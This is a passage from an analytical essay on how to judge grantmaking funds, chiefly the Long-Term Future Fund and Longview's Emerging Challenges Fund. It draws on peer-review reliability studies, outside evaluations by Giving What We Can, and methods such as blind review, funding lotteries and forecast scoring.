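This is also why hits-based giving can be used to excuse any record. One of the game's critics complained that a fund that expects most of its grants to fail never has to call anything a mistake, and so can't learn from its mistakes. A fund can avoid this by saying how often it expects a hit and how large a hit would be. If it claims that one grant in 100 is a hit, 50 failures in a row are only weak evidence against the claim, because 50 grants would produce no hits 61% of the time. After 820 grants, about the LTFF's total, the chance of no hits is below 0.03%, and donors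 can ask the fund to name the eight or so it should have.

A claim of one hit in 1,000 grants would be nearly impossible to check, since a fund with 820 grants would have a 44% chance of no hits even if the claim were true. The fund would also have to define a hit before it looked at the results, or it could count its most impressive grants as hits afterwards. A commenter on the game dispute suggested that funds label grants as hits-based when they make them, which would also stop a fund from calling a grant a long shot only after it had failed.

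### How often expert reviewers agree

Governments have studied how research projects are selected far more than charities have. The NIH gives most of its money through peer review, in which panels of scientists score applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers didn't agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on its content.

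Part of the problem was turning opinions into numbers. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave quite different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

Discussing NIH grant applications brought reviewers on the same panel closer together without bringing different panels into agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. The LTFF's managers in April 2019 also talked until they agreed, so their agreement is weak evidence that another committee would have chosen the same grants.

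However, all of these applications had eventually won NIH funding, some after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports. Ranking good applications is harder than separating them from bad ones. Researchers often measure agreement among reviewers by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites earlier reliability estimates of 0 to 0.50 for groups of reviewers, several based on a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. With the full range, reliability was at least 0.6.

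*Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* found a similar pattern in a two-stage Canadian competition. Reliability fell from 0.54 in the first stage to 0.25 in the second, after about two thirds of the applicants had been eliminated. The stages used different criteria, which may explain some of the fall. A wider range of proposals doesn't always produce agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down, and agreed very little.

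Reviewers agree more often on which applications to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including smaller ones such as the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

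Most of the disagreement arose because reviewers reacted differently to the same proposal. Correcting each score for how harsh or generous its reviewer generally was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. More thorough reviews had 6% less disagreement, but reviews by specialists had 15% more. Specialists may notice problems that others miss and then differ over how serious they are, so more disagreement among them doesn't mean their judgement is worse.

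Some funders do report high agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found that the experts reviewing a proposal, usually three, gave it similar scores both before and after discussion. This may be partly because most proposals were good and scored well. When nearly every application gets a high score, reviewers' scores can be close even if the reviewers can't tell which application is best. The Foundation Dam in Norway had the smallest differences between its reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability of the four funders.

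### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have compared their scores with later results. Li and Agha studied NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008, comparing grants in the same field and year and accounting for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. When two grants' scores differed by one standard deviation (about ten percentile points), the grant with the worse score typically led to 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The gap was 19% for high-impact publications and 14% for later patents. The reviewers had therefore noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

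Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

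The two findings are compatible. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reviewers can recognise the top 2% and the weak applications, but can barely rank those between 2% and 20%, where the NIH usually sets its funding cutoff. The paper notes that fame could also explain the success of the top 2%, since famous scientists may attract both good scores and more citations. Li and Agha's controls reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

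*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance and that its best-documented effect is a bias against innovative work. It also cites a study of an Australian competition with 2,705 applications. Only 9% of all applications, or about 240, won with every simulated set of reviewers, and 59% of the 620 funded projects would have lost with some sets. Those projects may have lost only rarely, so the results don't show that the competition was a lottery.

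Weak predictions can still be useful when results are heavy-tailed. If a fund supports the top-scoring 20% of its applicants, grant values are lognormal, and scores and log values are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then its average grant is worth Φ(ρσ − 0.84) ÷ 0.2 times as much as the average grant chosen at random. Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural log of grant value, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

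| Correlation (ρ) | Variation explained | Gain over a lottery if σ is 1 | Gain if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 47% | 102% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 83% | 181% |

So scores that explain only 1% of the variation could still make a fund's grants 15–30% more valuable. The calculation assumes that scores are as good at identifying exceptional projects as ordinary ones, which may be too optimistic if reviewers dislike innovative work. Li and Agha found that scores were more closely related to the number of high-impact publications than to the total number of publications, which is mildly encouraging.

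Fang and colleagues instead proposed that reviewers pick out the best 20% of applications and that the NIH choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities. Whether this makes sense depends on the cost of ranking. For a fund with $1 million to give, a 15% gain from ranking is worth $150,000, which would pay for a lot of reviewing. For a fund with $50,000, it is worth $7,500, and a lottery among the plausible applicants might be the better choice.

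### How much of this applies to small funds

The results on agreement probably carry over best. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is within the Norwegian range, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of 0.25k ÷ (1 + 0.25(k − 1)), or 0.50 for three reviews and 0.75 for nine. The LTFF's usual three votes, when it had them, would therefore have been weak evidence that a grant averaging 2.9 was better than one averaging 2.7. Their reliability may have been below 0.50, because managers could read the investigator's opinion before voting.

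Small funds have an easier task than the NIH in one respect. NIH applicants are mostly trained scientists with polished proposals, while the LTFF also received many plainly unsuitable applications. Its managers were probably good at rejecting those. The NIH evidence suggests they would have been much less reliable at choosing among plausible applicants near the funding bar.

It is harder to say whether small funds predict results better or worse than the NIH. Their managers often know the applicants, may have funded them before, and can ask questions when a proposal is unclear. But they spend only a few hours on each application, and many applicants have no track record. The NIH studies also measure citations and patents, which appear within a few years but may not show whether a grant reduced existential risk. A grant can lead to a highly cited AI paper that does nothing to make AI safer,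 or to an important conversation with an official that leaves no public record.

Parikh argues that people with deep experience make better grantmakers. They may be better at seeing promise that others miss, but the disagreement among Norwegian specialists suggests that a fund relying on one specialist shouldn't assume a second would agree. The LTFF kept managers' scores and asked grantees for progress reports every six months, so it had the material to test this, but it has not published a comparison of the two.

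### Grants that do harm

Hits-based giving is safe only if failed grants do nothing worse than waste money. When grant outcomes are heavy-tailed, a few harmful grants could outweigh all of a fund's successes. EA Funds told donors that its risk ratings described only the chance of a grant having little or no effect, and that managers tried to avoid grants that might do significant harm.

The unilateralist's curse increases this danger when any one of many funders can pay for a project alone. For example, 20 funders might each estimate the value of a project that would do one unit of harm, with a typical error of one unit. If each pays whenever its own estimate is positive, there is a 97% chance that at least one will fund the project.

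Giving every funder a veto would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also let the most pessimistic funder stop good projects. Each funder could instead demand a higher estimate before paying for anything that might do harm:

| Rule | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that someone funds a project worth one unit of good |
|---|---|---|
| One funder pays if its estimate is above 0 | 16% | 84% |
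| Any of five pays if its estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any of five pays if its estimate is above 0.8 | 17% | 99% |

The higher bar removes almost all of the extra danger and excludes very few good projects, because each has five chances to find a supporter. These numbers assume that the funders' mistakes are independent. If the funders all trust the same adviser, adding more of them raises the chance of a harmful grant by less, but a good project that the adviser dislikes also has fewer real chances.

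Funders also disagree about what counts as harm. Habryka recommended Alexander Turner's grant but worried that it could draw attention away from better approaches to AI alignment. Some critics of the video game grant thought that such grants damaged effective altruism's reputation and so reduced donations to global health charities. Defenders replied that a harmless project that looks odd is nothing like fraud, and that a fund that avoided every such project could do very little. Neither side had measured the effect on donations.

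If the critics were right, some of the harm from the LTFF's decision fell on charities that had no say in it. Consulting those charities about every unusual $100,000 grant would be impractical. Consulting other funders about the few proposals that could cause serious harm would be much easier, and a funder considering one needs to know how many others have turned it down and why.

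## Outside assessments of the funds

Even when results can't show whether a fund chooses grants well, outsiders can examine how it chooses them. Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income and recommends where to give it, did this in 2023 for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and for Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. It said, when announcing its conclusions about the LTFF and several other evaluators, that nobody had independently evaluated their work before, although Nuño Sempere had reviewed 23 LTFF grants two years earlier. Sempere looked at what grantees did with the money, while Giving What We Can mostly looked at how the fund made its decisions.

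### What an assessor can inspect

An assessor can start with a sample of past decisions, read what the fund knew at the time, and ask whether the reasons support the grant, whether anyone argued against it, and how the fund settled on the amount. The sample should include rejected applications, because a fund's mistakes can affect which projects it rejects as well as which it funds.

A commenter gave an example of this in the discussion where Animal Charity Evaluators (2024), which recommends animal charities, replied to a later evaluation. In a slightly simplified version, 100 projects are all worth about 10 units per dollar, and a fund can afford 16 of them. Because the fund works quickly, its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The fund picks the 16 projects with the highest estimates, and those estimates average about 14.5, although the projects are worth about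 10. An assessor who reads only those 16 write-ups will find every one impressive. Someone who also reads the rejections might notice that similar projects received very different estimates.

An assessor can also find out how many hours staff spend on each application, whether they know the subject, and whether they decide on their friends' proposals. Finally, the assessor can ask what extra money would pay for, since a fund with excellent past grants may have nothing good left to support.

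### The 2023 evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund

Giving What We Can chose to evaluate the LTFF partly because its own donors were giving the fund a lot of money. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. If the researchers had spent all of that time reading the 327 grants the LTFF made between January 2022 and April 2023, they would have had less than 15 minutes for each.

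The assessors began with a general list of questions and asked the fund for information. They then wrote down the few questions whose answers would determine whether they could rely on the fund, and let the fund suggest changes. This probably helped them avoid misunderstandings, but it also gave the fund some influence over its own assessment.

The researchers concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. They also counted its shortage of money in its favour, since a fund with good applications waiting is more likely to use a donation well. The grants the LTFF had put on hold that July support this point. The summary doesn't give the number of grants the researchers read or identify the experts they asked, so it is hard to know how much to rely on their praise for the applicants. Asya Bergal had made a similar claim three months earlier,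 though as the fund's departing chair she was not an outside assessor. She wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the LTFF saw opportunities other funders missed because it was the only one to accept applications for anything at any time.

The criticisms have better support. Giving What We Can wanted the LTFF to record more and better reasoning for its grants and to answer applicants faster. Like Bergal, it attributed both problems to the fund's difficulty in keeping up with applications. Someone at EA Funds, replying to another outside report, the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, also accepted that evaluating grants still took too long, but thought most comparable funds were slower.

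Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF anyway, because it knew of no clearly better way to donate to reduce catastrophic risks. This endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because the only other fund it had examined in this area was Longview's. It had not yet looked at a similar fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Several large funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't take money from ordinary donors. Manifund did, but Giving What We Can regarded it as a platform rather than an expert evaluator.

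The standard for passing had also changed. At first, an evaluator had to reliably find the most cost-effective opportunities, given some plausible set of values. Outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet this standard if it were taken literally. The team then looked for evaluators to which it had found no clearly better alternative. Giving What We Can said in answer to questions that November that the only evaluator in a cause might pass if a donor with plausible values would choose it over the best option in another cause.

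So the recommendation meant that the LTFF was a sensible choice for donors who already wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. It didn't mean that the fund checked its grants as carefully as GiveWell, which Giving What We Can recommended at the same time. One donor later said that the two had seemed comparable because they were recommended together.

The researchers acknowledged that they had conflicts of interest, lacked expertise in catastrophic risks, and had little outside help. They also said they had limited access to information because the LTFF wasn't set up for this kind of inspection. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were both projects of Effective Ventures.

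### A fund that Giving What We Can had started

The conflict of interest was greater for the other fund. Giving What We Can had proposed it in 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written its launch announcement and grant reports. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* described the LTFF as an excellent choice for donors who already knew a lot about effective altruism, and the new fund as one meant to make sense to everyone else. The new fund received $1.5 million in 2025. The announcement had suggested that, in the best case, it might follow the path of GiveWell, which was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

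Townsend (2023) disclosed this conflict near the beginning of *Evaluation report*. Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund, and Longview took full ownership and renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund. This reduced future conflicts, but Townsend and his colleagues were still judging an idea their own organisation had promoted.

The evaluators saw more material than most donors do. Longview gave them some private information on every grant the fund had made, including almost the full reasoning for several. For the rest, they saw the explanation Longview had given donors, which usually left out some considerations. They also saw part or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, its questionnaires for grantees, and an annotated list of its advisers. Longview had anonymised some of the material. Only one of the cases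 they saw was a project that Longview had examined thoroughly and then not funded.

The other grants were relevant because a donation to the fund often paid for something another funder would have supported. This left Longview's wealthy clients or Coefficient Giving with more money for other grants, so the donation's value depended partly on how well they spent it.

Townsend described two grants without naming them. The first, from the fund, was for technical work. Longview had consulted two highly qualified independent advisers and a previous funder, and had made later payments depend on the first year's performance. Townsend looked for gaps in the argument and found no important ones. But he didn't know the technical area, so he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the premises.

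The second grant, which Longview had made several years earlier outside the fund, is more informative because Longview had predicted how the grantee would do on key measures. Longview hadn't fully checked those predictions, but Townsend compared them with public information and found that the grantee had done as well as Longview expected or better. This is evidence that Longview can predict how well a grantee will do, though it comes from one case and doesn't show whether the work reduced any risk. Townsend also noticed that Longview's assessment of the people involved contained nothing negative, which made him doubt that it was balanced.

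Longview's checking was uneven. It didn't require staff to make forecasts, and they reviewed the ones they did make only when renewing a grant. At least one investigation barely discussed how much money to give. The fund's public reports also left out the arguments against its grants, although the internal documents nearly always contained some. Townsend accepted much of the blame for this omission on behalf of Giving What We Can, which had written the reports.

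### How the two funds compared

The table combines Townsend's comparison with more recent figures for grant size and the LTFF's own account of its follow-up.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Average grant in 2025 | $58,000 | About $250,000, if it gave away what it received |
| Usual grantee | Individuals and small or new projects | Larger organisations |
| Causes | More AI | A deliberate mix |
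| Funding bar | A minimum average score | None; staff informally ranked the options |
| Time per grant | Less | More |
| Public explanations | Less information, but more balanced | More information, but little on downsides |
| Checking afterwards | Progress reports every six months, no published review | Some forecasts, checked when renewing a grant |
| Effect of a donation | More often funds work that would otherwise go unfunded | More often frees other funders' money |

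Townsend thought the LTFF had more room to improve its process, but he didn't conclude that Longview made better grants. In 2022 he had suggested that some of the LTFF's small grants might be more cost-effective than the typical grant from Longview's new fund. After studying both funds, he no longer held that view and found no good reason to prefer either. Giving What We Can split the money in its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them.

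The last row of the table may matter more than the quality of the paperwork. Suppose an Emerging Challenges Fund grant is worth 100, with an 80% chance that somebody else would have paid for it, and an LTFF grant is worth 90, with a 20% chance. If the other funders would spend the money they save on something worth 80, the first grant adds 84 and the second adds 88. If they would spend it on something worth 100, the first adds 100 and the second adds 92. A donor's choice could therefore depend on how good the big funders' next-best projects are, which the donor couldn't learn from either fund's files.

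### Two criteria applied to the Long-Term Future Fund

Donors who want to compare funds themselves can use the 4Ts Framework, a guide of about 50 pages from Elevate Philanthropy, which advises donors and foundations. It divides the assessment of a fund into four parts, each with smaller factors, questions to ask and rules for scoring the answers. The framework is meant to work across causes and takes no position on which cause matters most, so it can help donors judge how well a fund pursues its goal but not whether the goal is worth pursuing.

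The questions in Townsend's appendix form a simpler scheme. The first group is about values, such as whose welfare an evaluator counts. The second is about the quality of the evaluator's work: whether it really looks for the most effective grants, uses good methods, has enough skilled staff, avoids bad incentives and communicates honestly. Giving What We Can used these as starting questions and didn't score the answers, but a donor could give 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes.

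The Long-Term Future Fund deserves a 1 on whether it has a clear bar and a transparent test for meeting it. It published its bar of 2.9 along with fictional examples, and few funders tell donors this much. The test was less transparent because a score was often just one manager's overall impression, and outsiders usually couldn't learn why a project got a 3.1 instead of a 2.7.

Another question is whether the evaluator checks what its grants led to. The LTFF did some of this privately but never published a review, so it scores 1 if private checking counts and 0 if donors need to see the results.

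Adding the two scores would be misleading because the second matters more. A fund that studies its past grants can learn whether projects it scored at 4 do better than projects it scored at 3. Without such study, even a precisely stated bar may not separate better projects from worse ones.

### Judging process within a small community

The main objection to these evaluations is that people in one small community were vouching for each other. Giving What We Can chose which evaluators to examine partly by surveying 16 organisations that raise money for effective charities. The outside reviewers of Townsend's report worked for Founders Pledge and Effective Giving, two organisations in the same movement. When asked how widely it looked for examples of good practice, Giving What We Can said it might someday study an evaluator completely outside effective altruism, but would probably look at more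 familiar ones first.

This kind of review could easily miss a shared mistake. If a whole community overestimates how much a type of AI research reduces risk, the applicant, the references, the fund's advisers and the assessor may all make the same error. Townsend acknowledged that experts in catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, so an assessor's choice of experts could determine the assessor's conclusion.

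Assessors may also judge a fund more by its documents than by its decisions. Animal Charity Evaluators suspected that its long public reviews had counted against it, because Giving What We Can's comments seemed to be based more on those reviews than on the quality of its internal decisions. The LTFF had the opposite problem. A manager with excellent judgement who wrote three lines about each grant might look less careful than a worse one who wrote three pages.

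Giving What We Can's evaluations were more than a formality, however, since three of the eight completed in the 2023 and 2024 rounds did not lead to a recommendation. One commenter had expected the project to be a "rubber stamp" but changed his mind after reading the first results. But both funds for catastrophic risks passed, and Giving What We Can had no strong evaluator in that field to compare them with.

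Unlike the LTFF, Founders Pledge's global health fund had to compete with GiveWell, which made a recommendation harder to earn. Giving What We Can didn't recommend the fund, partly because of errors and poorly justified assumptions in its cost-effectiveness calculations (*Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*). The LTFF could hardly have passed that test, since its managers rarely made such calculations. Founders Pledge's research director replied that checking grants of $50,000 to $200,000 as carefully as GiveWell does would leave less time for finding new ones. The LTFF could have defended its own small grants in the same way.

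The best reply to these complaints is that donors have to choose before the results are known. Someone giving in December 2023 couldn't wait ten years to see which AI safety researchers did important work, so even a weak guide would have been worth having. If one fund does 50% more good per dollar than another, an assessment that raises the chance of choosing the better one from 50% to 60% adds about five cents of value per dollar donated. On $1 million that is $50,000, probably far more than ten days of two researchers' time would cost.

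The 2023 evaluations didn't deliver this benefit, because splitting money equally between two funds has the same expected value as choosing one by tossing a coin. They were useful to donors because the evaluators looked for reasons to avoid either fund, such as a careless process or no thought for possible harm, and found none that seemed decisive. The evaluators also identified specific faults for both funds to correct. The reply is less convincing for the LTFF than for a new fund, because by 2023 it had been making grants for six years and an assessor could have followed up some of the early ones.

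### Where matters stood in late 2026

Giving What We Can had hoped to examine Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund in 2024. Instead, *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covered Founders Pledge's global health fund and two programmes run by Animal Charity Evaluators. Whitfield, a researcher at Giving What We Can, later discussed an evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how charities affect wellbeing. No evaluation of a catastrophic-risk fund seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The LTFF has now closed, and the Emerging Challenges Fund is closing.

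Giving What We Can says the 2023 verdict doesn't carry over to the LTFF's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, because the fund has new managers and a somewhat different remit. It lists the fund as supported but not recommended. To be listed as supported, a programme only needs to work on an important problem and look reasonably promising from public information.

Giving What We Can did find it encouraging that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund about $1 million they could have granted themselves. The managers knew the field and had other uses for the money, so this is some evidence in the fund's favour. But Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, now advises its successor, so he wasn't impartial.

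Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once it has made enough grants to review. By then the fund will have been open for about six months. Few of its grants will have produced decisive results, so the researchers will again have to judge it mainly by its grant decisions and the written reasons for them.

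## What evidence would show that a fund is effective

A fund's value is the total counterfactual impact of its grants, minus what the money and the applicants' time could have done elsewhere:

Value = Σ (result with the grant − result without it) − cost of the money − cost of applicants' time

Suppose a fund makes four grants of $50,000. Three produce nothing, and nobody else would have paid for them. The fourth leads to a project worth $300,000, but there was a 60% chance that another funder would have supported it. In that case, the grant frees the other funder to spend its money on something worth $80,000. The successful grant therefore added 40% of $300,000 plus 60% of $80,000, or $168,000. If five people applied for each grant and each spent 20 hours on the application, their time, valued at $50 an hour, comes to $5,000 per grant.

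| | The fund's own tally | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| Successful project | $300,000 | $168,000 |
| Three failed projects | $0 | $0 |
| Money for four grants | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Applicants' time | Not counted | −$20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | −$52,000 |

The fund lost $52,000, although it seems to have produced $100,000 more than it spent. It would have broken even if the chance of other funding had been 36% instead of 60%. No fund can observe this probability for a single grant, so evaluators have to estimate it from groups of applicants.

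### Reviewing past grants without knowing who paid

The simplest study would have reviewers score the outcome of every finished grant. To keep the reviewers from favouring a fund they like, someone would remove the funder's name and mix in grants from other funders. If two reviewers had each spent two hours on each of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants, at $75 an hour, the review would have cost about $246,000, or 0.7% of what the fund gave away.

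Nobody has published a blind review of any of these funds. Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 early LTFF grants, but worked alone and knew which fund had paid for the work. Sempere still noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the rest. A full review could test that pattern, and if it held, the fund could change which applicants it prefers.

Reviewing a random sample takes less work, but a sample the size of Sempere's would probably miss every one-in-a-hundred hit. A reviewer would need to sample about 255 of the LTFF's 820 grants to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It would be more efficient to ask managers, grantees and critics to nominate the best and worst grants, study those closely, and use a random sample to estimate how the others did.

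Blinding won't stop reviewers who know the field from recognising well-known projects. Reviewers will also mostly see what happened with the grant, but to estimate what would have happened without it, they need information about people who didn't get the money.

### How many grants a comparison needs

By the usual standards, a study should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A study comparing success rates p₁ and p₂ therefore needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² grants in each group. For rates of 30% and 45%, that is 7.85 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 grants per group.

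| Success rates to tell apart | Grants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 30% and 45% | 160 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,370 |

The LTFF's 820 grants, split into two equal groups, would have been just enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 40% one. The fund could therefore have learned whether, for example, grants for career changes succeeded much more often than grants for independent research, but it could not have detected a difference of five percentage points.

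Comparing average value is much harder than comparing success rates, because a few grants may account for most of the value. If grant values are lognormal with a σ of 2, detecting that one group's average value is 50% higher than another's would take roughly 5,500 grants in each group, more than six times the LTFF's lifetime total. A small fund can therefore hope to measure its success rate, but not the average value of its grants.

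### Applicants just above and just below the bar

Applicants who barely won a grant probably resemble those who barely missed one. If the winners do better later, the money is a likely reason. This comparison takes little work, because the fund has already made the decisions and only needs to find out what both groups did next.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One explanation is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. In New Zealand, *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* found somewhat larger effects for the Marsden Fund, a government programme for basic research. Funded teams published 6–15% more papers, or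 22–26% more when weighted by citations. The panel's second-round opinions of the proposals didn't predict which would do well.

If rejected applicants can get money elsewhere, the comparison underestimates a fund's value. In the example above, it would measure the 40% of $300,000 that depended on the grant, but would miss the $48,000 of expected value from the money the other funder saved, because that value goes to other people's projects, which the study doesn't follow.

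The LTFF's records allow a natural comparison of this kind, between applicants who scored from 2.0 to 2.5 before the fund raised its bar in November 2022 and applicants who scored in that range afterwards. If the fund made grants at an even pace, about 57 of the grants it made earlier that year were in this range, far fewer than the 160 the comparison would need. FTX also collapsed that month, which made other funding scarcer for the later group.

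The method also requires that nobody adjusts scores to lift a favoured application above the funding bar. Such adjustments would be hard to rule out at the LTFF because its managers scored with the bar in mind. Government programmes have a related problem when staff can overrule the reviewers. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examined an NIH training programme, concluded that comparisons around a cut-off don't suit many science-funding schemes and should be used with caution.

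When a funder temporarily lowers its bar, the results can show whether the bar was in the right place. Extra government money in 2009 allowed the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects that had met the usual standard. This suggests the institute lost little by funding lower-ranked projects, though it doesn't prove the two groups were equally good.

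The same paper followed 10,625 papers that a major AI conference had rejected, and compared rules for choosing which of them to accept after all. Papers chosen by average score later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic. Choosing by one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as a lottery. This is a warning for the S-process, in which a single evaluator can fund a project. But the study is only a partial test of the S-process, because it measured average citations, while the S-process is supposed to find rare successes and lets evaluators discuss a project and investigate it further. Later citations could be verified for only 70% of the rejected papers, and a fund following up rejected applicants would probably lose touch with some of them too.

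### Drawing lots among borderline applications

A lottery removes the main doubt about these comparisons, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the usual version, in which reviewers remove ineligible and weak applications and the funder then picks at random from the rest until the money runs out. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that funders using such lotteries include the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation.

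Few of these lotteries have yet been evaluated for what the money achieved. The main exception is the lottery run by the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. Researchers followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers and received 6% more citations. But the trial was too small to show whether the funding worked, since the 95% interval for publications ran from 33% fewer to 39% more.

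The British Academy first awarded its small research grants this way in 2022, mainly to save assessors' time and reduce bias. The grants are worth up to £10,000 each. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported after four rounds that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. Those results don't show what the recipients did with the money. Two independent academics are analysing the trial.

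A small fund would struggle to find enough applicants who are truly borderline. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that when the Swiss National Science Foundation let its fellowship panels draw lots for applications they couldn't separate, they did so for only 8 of 134, or 6%. The LTFF received about 75 applications a month in 2023. At 6%, it would have needed almost six years to collect 320 applicants for a comparison between two groups of 160, and at least two more years to see results. If it had drawn lots among the middle 20%, it could have collected them in 21 months.

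A wider group can include proposals of clearly different quality, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* points out that a simple lottery above a threshold can fund a proposal while rejecting a clearly stronger one. A fund could avoid this by pairing applications of similar quality and tossing a coin within each pair. The coin toss adds almost no expense, since the fund would have spent the money on somebody in the group anyway.

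Lotteries test only marginal grants, so they provide no evidence about the applications a fund was sure about, which may include most of its major successes. The FTX Future Fund chose its regrantors partly at random, which could have tested a whole programme, but the fund collapsed before publishing a comparison.

### Scoring the forecasts that grantmakers write down

A manager who recommends a grant can record a forecast, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will publish a paper within a year. Evaluators usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

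Coefficient Giving scored its staff's forecasts when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 forecasts, and that the 743 it had scored had an average Brier score of 0.217. Their confidence was fairly accurate overall, but they were poor at telling which events would happen. When they were more than 90% sure, they were right only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such forecasts. Prieto thought more accurate forecasts would take much more work, since staff wrote most of them in seconds or minutes.

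GiveWell's researchers made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had results by the time *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) appeared. Events they considered 10–20% likely happened 25% of the time. GiveWell found that its researchers and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts came due before anyone had the data to score them. For example, one was about what GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would be by April 2023, but GiveWell hadn't updated the estimate by then.

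A small fund has enough time to make forecasts. If LTFF managers had recorded three forecasts for every grant, they would have made about 2,460 over nine years, which would have taken 82 hours at two minutes each. The fund could then have found out which managers' judgement deserved the most weight.

Managers may choose easy questions to forecast, or write down a 90% chance of success because they want colleagues to approve a grant. At Coefficient, the person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true, often when considering whether to renew the grant. More importantly, a manager can accurately predict results that don't matter. Correctly forecasting that a student will write two papers shows that the manager understands the student, but not that the papers were worth $40,000.

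### Following careers and asking researchers what helped

Small grants often pay for people to enter a field, so an evaluator can check whether they stayed. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university records to tax and earnings data for people in laboratories that depended on a single NIH grant. When that funding lapsed for more than 30 days, their chance of no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. Even a short gap can therefore change careers, which supports the case for fast funders.

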